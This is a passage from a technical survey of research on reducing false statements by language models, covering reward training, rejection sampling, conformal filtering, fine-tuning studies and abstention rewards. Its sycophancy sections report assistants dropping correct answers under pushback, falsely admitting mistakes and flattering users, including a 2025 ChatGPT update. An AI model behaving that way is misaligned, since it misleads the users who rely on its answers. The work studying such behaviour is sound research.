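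The timing of the repetition had opposite effects in different model designs. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. GPT-2 has the same general design as GPT-3, so the T5 result is weak evidence about chatbots. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts when it writes freely. If so, some of the improvement could come from writing about fewer things.

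Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely confirming their theory. The work has some ties to them. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and his co-author Vempala for discussions, and the two listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as Kalai and Vempala.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

None of this shows that every language model must state falsehoods. A program that looks up capitals in a checked table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states one. The OpenAI preprint gives another example, a model that recites random passages from error-free training data. That model also avoids falsehoods, but it fails to capture the distribution of the language, which is the aim of pretraining.

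Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to reach a stronger conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In outline, they number the models and the prompts. They then define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second prompt as something that neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the prompt with its own number and on every later prompt.

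This proof assumes that each prompt has one designated answer and counts any other output, even "I don't know", as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues instead treat abstention as valid. The proof also defines the truth specifically so that the models fail. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but not how often a model must be wrong about capitals or birthdays in the real one.

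Other proofs concern what a generator loses by avoiding errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a generator that receives more and more valid sentences from an unknown language, along with a countable list of candidates that includes that language. "Language" here can mean any set of valid statements. They prove that a generator can always reach a point after which everything it produces is new and valid. However, their method may leave out much of the language, and they asked whether this loss was necessary.

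Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a generator usually cannot both avoid invalid statements and eventually cover all the unseen valid ones. The result holds for a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, and for most collections of candidate languages. The proof assumes that the generator learns only from valid examples. They also found that adding invalid examples, labelled as such, could make both goals achievable together.

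These results are compatible because a system can avoid falsehoods if it may decline to answer or leave things out, but not if it must answer every question or cover everything. How much a useful system has to leave out is an empirical question.

### The ideal result of reward training

To stop reward training from changing a model too much, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the reference model, which is the model before this training. There is an exact formula for the model that maximizes the reward minus this penalty.

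Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of a reply y, π(y) the new probability, r(y) the reward and β a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The training tries to maximise

F(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

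π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z, and putting this into F gives

F(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, so F is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

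Suppose the reference model answers a question falsely 60% of the time, correctly 30% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. The reward is −1 for a false answer, 1 for a true one and 0 for "I don't know", and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.6 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 3% |
| True | 0.3 | 1 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 92% |
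| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 4% |

A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. With β = 2, the false answer still has a probability of 38% and the true one only 52%.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a false answer earns 0 instead of −1. At β = 0.5, the new probabilities are 21% false, 76% true and 3% "I don't know". The true answer still becomes more likely, but a false answer remains six times as likely as an abstention, as it was before training, because both earn the same reward.

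The calculation assumes that the reward identifies the true answer and that training reaches the optimum. If raters reward a convincing falsehood, the same formula makes that falsehood more likely.

### Control by a classifier

A classifier that estimates whether a text has some property C, such as politeness, can steer a model in the same way. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | C) = P(y) × P(C | y) ÷ P(C)

This is the reward formula with β = 1 and a reward of ln P(C | y). Suppose a model writes a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the classifier gives the rude reply a 5% chance of being polite and the polite one a 95% chance. The products are 0.045 and 0.095, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, the polite reply's probability is 68%. Cubing the classifier's estimates, which is equivalent to setting β to one third, raises it to 99.9%. Many methods apply the classifier token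 by token, which only approximates this result.

Both methods multiply existing probabilities, so a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Suppose that in the earlier example the true answer starts at one in a billion, the false one at 90% and "I don't know" at 10%. With the same rewards and β = 0.5, the true answer rises to only about 3 in 100 million, while "I don't know" rises to 45%. Training can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" even when it can't realistically teach it the fact.

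In theory, a much smaller β, about 0.054, would raise the probability of the true answer to 50%. But training on the model's own replies would almost never reward that answer, because the model would almost never produce it.

### Guaranteed generation by rejection sampling

Classifier control becomes a strict rule if the classifier scores every text as either 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The ideal result is the original model's distribution restricted to texts that pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) aims for this distribution.

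Fine-tuning alone cannot enforce an absolute rule on a model's output, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Banning tokens during decoding can enforce some rules, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the outputs that remain. Suppose a model starts a review with "very" or "quite" equally often, follows "very" with "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%, and always follows "quite" with "good". Among the reviews without "bad", about 9% are "very good" and 91% are "quite good". If the decoder instead blocks "bad" whenever it comes up, "very" is always followed by "good", and the split becomes 50–50.

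Kim and colleagues also prove that, for some rules, no efficient next-token model can match the target exactly, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP (that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check). In their construction, the model writes a puzzle followed by a solution, and the filter checks the solution. To match the target exactly, the model would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution while writing the puzzle.

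Rejection sampling avoids these difficulties by drawing a complete text, checking it and starting again if the text fails. Every text it returns passes the filter, provided the model gives some passing text a probability above zero. If the draws come from the original model, the results also follow the target distribution exactly.

The drawback is the number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues required the string "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only about one draw in 435 passed. They therefore trained a second model, a′, to approximate the target g, and drew from that. If g′ is the distribution of the accepted texts and A the share of draws accepted, then

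KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − ln A

Both terms on the right are zero or positive, so bringing a′ closer to the target limits both the distortion and the number of wasted draws. In the experiment, the share of draws accepted rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, with little distortion. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts were less varied and the word tended to appear near the start.

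Filtering guarantees only that the output passes the filter. That is enough for a required word, because a program can check for it exactly. But no program can check in general whether a text is true, so a filter meant to block false statements can let some through.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use an imperfect estimate of truth and control how often it fails. Their method breaks an answer into atomic claims, gives each claim a confidence score and deletes the claims that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using answers that people have already checked.

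Suppose there are 99 checked answers and the goal is that at least 90% of new answers contain no false claims. For each checked answer, the method finds the highest confidence score of any false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would remove all its false claims. The method then sorts these 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off for all new answers.

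A new answer also has an unknown cut-off that would make it error-free. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off in use, which would then remove every false claim.

The proof holds even when the confidence scores are poor. The method then deletes more of the answer, and an empty answer counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems. They report correctness guarantees of 80–90% while keeping most of the original output.

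The guarantee is an average over questions and over the choice of checked answers. If half the questions concern famous people and half obscure ones, a 90% average could be 99% for the first group and 81% for the second, so a user who asks only about obscure people is not assured of 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if users begin to ask different kinds of questions from those in the checked set. "Correct" here means accepted by the people who checked the answers.

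### Linear semantic control

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) gives a guarantee for the model's activations, not for its finished text. The method, linear semantic control, first trains a probe for each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to estimate a property of the text, such as how likely it is to be toxic. It multiplies each activation in a list x by its weight in a list W, then converts the sum, W·x, into a score between 0 and 1.

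While the model writes, the method checks this score at each chosen layer. It does nothing if the score lies within the permitted range. If the score is too high, the method adds the smallest change that brings it down to the limit:

θ = (c − W·x) ÷ ‖W‖² × W

Here c is the total that corresponds to the limit, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, with two activations x = (3, 1) and weights W = (1, 2), the total is 3 + 2 = 5, which the logistic function converts to a score of 99.3%. For a limit of 50%, c is 0, so θ = (0 − 5)/5 × (1, 2) = (−1, −2). The new activations are x + θ = (2, −1), so the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the score is exactly 50%.

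The proof guarantees that the probe's score ends up within the chosen range at every controlled layer. This guarantee extends to the text only if the probe perfectly predicts the property of the final output for every possible set of activations. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this rarely holds. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity in the middle layers and somewhat over 80% for negative sentiment.

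Experiments on three models with two to eight billion weights showed the same gap. The activations always landed in the chosen range, and stricter limits reduced the number of toxic or negative texts but never eliminated them. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked better. When the prompts resembled the text used to train the probes, a separate classifier gave Gemma's output a 91% average probability of being Spanish. When the prompts were computer code, that figure fell to 29%, although Llama's fell only from 99% to 89%. Gemma often made the mistake of writing in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese.

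## Training experiments with human-written examples and human judges

Researchers cannot establish by proof whether people will prefer a model's replies or find fewer errors in them, so they fine-tune a model on material from people and have people compare its output with the original model's. OpenAI ran two such experiments on GPT-3, one with 80 written answers and one with tens of thousands of prompts.

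### PALMS

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tested whether a very small set of texts could change how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects. They chose eight categories and wrote a position for the model to take on each. On human appearance, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad matters such as history, technology and government policy. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed categories in which the model had initially done badly.

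To test whether any well-written text would improve the output, Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The base, control and PALMS models, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights, then answered new questions on the eight categories. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

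The PALMS models scored highest, and their advantage grew with model size. At the largest size, the PALMS model also had the lowest automatic toxicity score, followed by the control model and then the base model. On most tests of general ability, the PALMS model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the base model's.

However, the control passages were not in the question-and-answer form used in the test, so part of the gain may have come from practice with the format. New stereotypes also replaced some old ones. When the models completed phrases such as "she was very", the base models' most common descriptions of women included a slur. The PALMS models' most common descriptions included "Independent" but also "Tomboy", which Solaiman and Dennison counted as a new bias. The raters scored agreement with chosen positions, so the experiment is evidence about control, not accuracy.

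### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues added human judgement to the training. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote example replies, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict them token by token.

The second stage produced a reward model, a separate network that estimates how much people would like a reply. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team trained a model with six billion weights to give each reply a score r. For a pair in which the contractor preferred reply w to reply l, the training minimises

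loss = −ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a contractor would prefer w. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores w two points above l, and 2.13 if it scores w two points below l.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The training run used 256,000 replies, none of them rated by people. A penalty kept the model close to its first-stage version, as in the reweighting formula, with β set to 0.02.

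Reward training worsened GPT-3's results on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing pretraining text into the third stage. That training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

### What people preferred, and what was true

The contractors judged replies to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so fine-tuning did more to satisfy them than a hundredfold increase in size. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions, so part of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people had to prompt it.

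Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement "small but significant". Their automatic scores for the largest models depended heavily on the prompt, which contained six example questions with answers, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, or both. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative, with the percentage that were truthful in brackets.

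| Prompt | GPT-3 | After imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 25% (28%) | 27% (52%) | 69% (71%) |
| Instruction | 23% (57%) | 26% (67%) | 49% (82%) |
| Both | 24% (44%) | 21% (85%) | 32% (61%) |

InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 ranges from about 1.3 to 2.7 times. Training only on human-written examples made the model more truthful mainly by making it less informative, and the useful gain came with the reward-based stages of training. However, when people judged the answers, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

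Contractors also checked replies on tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what the supplied text supports. They found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's replies and 21% of InstructGPT's. This measures faithfulness to the text, which the contractors could judge reliably because they had the text in front of them.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) adds that the model trained only by imitation invented content in 8% of replies, compared with 17% for InstructGPT (slightly below the paper's figure) and 41% for GPT-3. Reward training therefore seems to have undone part of what imitation had achieved. One possible reason is that the contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Another is that the imitation-only model may have written very short replies,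 which would give it less opportunity to invent content. Ouyang and colleagues suspected such short replies in a different test, but they did not check either explanation.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one of them to "some experts". On other questions it hedged even though the answer was plain. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that this instruction had caused the hedging.

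### Imitating facts that a model does not know

The first stage might teach the model to state facts for which it has no basis, because the people who write the replies know things that the model may not. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this conjecture on the middle-sized version of Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers first had to establish what the model knew. For each question, they used ten prompts with different examples and collected 170 answers, some by always taking the most likely token and some by random sampling. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest by how reliably the right answer appeared. For example, when they asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, always taking the most likely token gave answers that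 included "Film director" and "Actor". The correct answer, "Journalist", appeared only in some of the random samples, so they classed this fact as weakly known.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on new questions had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

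accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up half the set lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Most of the loss came from known facts, and accuracy on the best-known ones fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

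The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, training on unknown answers to questions about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. This suggests that the model had learned, in general, to produce an answer whether or not it had one stored.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that the choice of fine-tuning facts can affect a model's accuracy even when none of the facts are new to it. In a small simulated system, they made sure that every fact in the fine-tuning data had appeared in pretraining and that the model could recall it in its original form. Fine-tuning on the rarest facts still gave about 10% lower accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the most common ones.

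Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next. A question about a person's occupation contains the person's name and the word "occupation", which marks the kind of answer wanted. If the model has stored the fact strongly, the name is the best guide to the answer, and training keeps the weight on it. If the fact is weakly stored, the name helps little, and the model can reduce its training error more easily by shifting weight to "occupation" and producing a common answer, such as "actor". After enough such examples, the model gives the name too little weight in other questions too, and produces generic guesses even when the facts are still stored in the network.

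Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a single-layer model. They define a fact's salience, S, as the amount by which the subject's name raises the score of the right answer. In their construction, the model answers wrongly once the share of attention on the name falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. If d were 0.6, the model would get a fact with a salience of 6 wrong only once the name's share fell to 10%, but it would get a fact with a salience of 2 wrong at 30%. Weakly stored facts, which cause the imbalance, are therefore also the most affected by it.

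The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with seven billion weights each. On three question sets, fine-tuning on the better-known half gave 4 to 7% higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the lesser-known half. Fine-tuning on the better-known half was also as accurate as fine-tuning on the whole set. The two studies differ somewhat on which facts are best to train on. Gekhman and colleagues got 43.6% accuracy from facts that their model sometimes got right and only 40.5% from those it always got right, so removing unknown facts seems wiser than keeping only those the model always gets right.

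Another remedy is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, the model then answered only 58.7% of questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Over all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. Extra training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

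Later work mostly supports the general finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 follow-up, describes a result by Sun and colleagues (2025) that is consistent with over-generalisation. After a model learns a new fact, the words of its answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. However, Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short questions, and Ghosal and colleagues used small models, so the size of the effect in leading 2026 systems is uncertain.

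### The loss of calibration

Reward training can also undo the calibration that pretraining tends to produce, because it favours the highest-scoring replies. A reply that scores slightly higher than the alternatives can end up with most of the probability, however doubtful it is.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much less so afterwards. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so outsiders cannot tell from this comparison which step caused the change.

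Experiments on open models suggest that the preference step harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after imitation training, and one also trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), direct preference optimization also gave the worst calibration of the methods compared.

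Much of the loss is reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a method that uses a pretrained model to correct a finished model's confidence, without needing labelled answers. The usual measure of the problem is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The method cut this gap from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on preferences.

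The gap also depends on the subject and the model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes confidence much easier to measure than it is for a long answer.

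### Sycophancy

If judges favour replies that agree with the user, reward training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They were more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
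- **Challenges.** After an answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.
- **Suggested answers.** When the user tentatively proposed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
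- **Repeated mistakes.** The user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To see whether human ratings could be the cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which reply people had preferred. The model was right for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

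Training on such ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. When Sharma and colleagues instead sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, repeated mistakes and agreement with wrong suggestions became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

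Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. Some of those versions had only been trained to imitate examples, so human ratings cannot be the whole explanation. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

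Results from different studies of sycophancy are hard to combine. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy, and found that researchers do not examine whether people perceive a model's replies as sycophantic.

The problem reached a very large public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

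The Decoder reported that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because other results were good, although some experts had raised concerns about its style. Several changes happened at the same time, including a new memory feature, so the effect of the ratings can't be separated from the rest. Still, the episode shows that an update can win users' approval and pass a company's usual checks while making the replies worse.

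### What the judges could check

These experiments measure human preference well, but they measure truth only as far as the judges can check it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so other groups might choose differently.

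Sharma and colleagues tested how well human judges recognise the truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired a persuasive reply that endorsed it with a reply that corrected it and explained why. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human ratings, scored the false reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the true reply contradicted the user without an explanation, the model scored the false one higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

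Sharma and colleagues then prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply it picked was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. They suggest combining more people's judgements or helping the judges with their task.

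## Training experiments with automatic accuracy scores

Human judges sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth, and careful checking is slow. A professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes for a single biography (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023). Several teams have therefore used software to give each of a model's replies an estimated accuracy score, then trained the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. This training reduces false statements, but it can also lead a model to write less or to stop answering.

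### Factuality tuning

Factuality tuning, a method from Tian and colleagues, starts with prompts such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft." The model writes several replies to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 splits each reply into atomic claims. A program then scores the claims in one of two ways.

One version uses an automatic form of FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source.

The other version uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B, an open model from Meta, answers the question 20 times, and the program groups matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 15 of the 20 answers were "the cello", the score would be 75%. The reply's score is the average over its claims. This works only if the model is reasonably calibrated, meaning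 that its more consistent answers are more often right. As described, the score measures the model's certainty about the question, not whether its answers agree with the claim, so a biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would get the same 75% for that claim.

Two replies to the same prompt then form a preference pair if their scores differ, with the higher-scoring reply preferred. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give up to 13,320, without any human labelling.

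### Direct preference optimization

InstructGPT's developers trained a reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with a single loss. It starts from the formula derived earlier for ideal reward training:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ and β are the reference model and the strength of the penalty, as before. Z is the same for all replies to a prompt. The reward model's loss contains only the difference between the rewards of the preferred reply w and the rejected reply l, so Z cancels:

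loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the difference inside the brackets becomes 0.69, which σ converts to 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41.

This loss can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops further. It also uses only the order of the two scores, so a reply that scores 3 percentage points higher is treated the same as one that scores 50 points higher.

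### Results of factuality tuning

Tian and colleagues tried the method on biographies of 355 well-known people and on questions about 200 medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. They kept 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions out of training and used them for the test, so the models could not score well just by memorising corrected answers.

The comparison models included Llama-2-chat (Meta's own assistant) and a model fine-tuned to imitate all the sampled replies, good and bad. Two other methods act while the model generates text. DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers, and inference-time intervention shifts the model's activations. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per reply for Llama-2-7B, and the percentage of claims that were correct.

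| Method | Biographies: correct / incorrect | % correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 69.0% |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
| Factuality tuning, Wikipedia score | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
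| Factuality tuning, own confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

The Wikipedia version's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies (10.5% of claims, compared with 25.2%) and 40% lower on medical questions. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because Llama-2-chat is a general assistant with different training. The imitation-only model is a better control, because factuality tuning adds only the preference step to it. The Wikipedia version's error rate was 65% lower than that model's on biographies and 41% lower on medical questions.

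The method also improved Llama-2-chat itself, but by less. The share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. Tuning made the writing of both base models plainer and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

### The incentive to say less

A score based on the share of correct claims can favour a shorter reply. Suppose one biography has 8 correct claims out of 10 and another has 5 out of 6. Their scores are 80% and 83%, so the shorter one counts as the better of the pair, although it has only one fewer error and three fewer correct claims. Subtracting errors from correct claims would reverse the order, with 6 points for the longer biography and 4 for the shorter.

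Whether this incentive works depends on the scorer. With the Wikipedia score, both base models made more correct claims on both tasks than with imitation alone. With the confidence score, the Llama-1 biographies had far fewer errors (2.9 instead of 12.2) but also fewer correct claims (10.6 instead of 13.8), so some of the drop in errors came from making fewer claims overall.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual rewards for training general assistants favour longer and more detailed replies, which give a model more opportunities to state falsehoods. They first tried to correct this on biographies alone, with 500 subjects for training and 183 for testing. One method was to train the model on more accurate biographies, which it had written itself with retrieved documents in its input.

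| Training of Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Imitate its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Imitate biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO: prefer its own higher-scoring biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO: prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The biographies written with documents scored 55.4%, yet training the model to prefer them made it much less accurate. This is probably because they contained facts the model did not have stored, so it learned to produce that kind of detail without the documents. This explanation agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on unknown facts. The most accurate text available is therefore not necessarily the best training material.

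To train Llama-2-70B for general use, Lin and colleagues first had the model classify each instruction by whether it called for a factual answer. A request for a history of coffee did, but a request for a story about a pig on the moon did not. For the factual instructions, they then trained the model on its own sampled replies instead of human ones.

DPO then used two sets of pairs, one based on how well replies followed instructions and the other on the share of their claims that retrieved documents supported. The researchers discarded a pair from the second set if its two replies differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. This prevents a sparse reply from being preferred for its precision when it fails to do what the user asked.

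FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore for biographies than a model with standard training. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred FLAME's replies to that model's 51.2% of the time. FLAME improved precision without an evident loss of helpfulness, partly by giving less detail on unfamiliar subjects, which is desirable if the missing details would have been wrong.

### Rewards for abstention

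Short questions leave no room for a less detailed answer, so a model must either answer or decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question and compares them with one another. Each reply gets an advantage,

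advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has two replies, one that says "I don't know" and one that is wrong. If the reward has only two values, 1 for correct and −1 for anything else, both replies get −1. Neither differs from the mean, so both advantages are zero and the model gets no signal favoring abstention over a wrong answer. If the reward has a third value, 0 for abstaining, the two rewards are 0 and −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for the wrong answer.

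Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than not answering only when the model's chance of being right, p, is above 50%, the threshold derived earlier for a penalty of one point.

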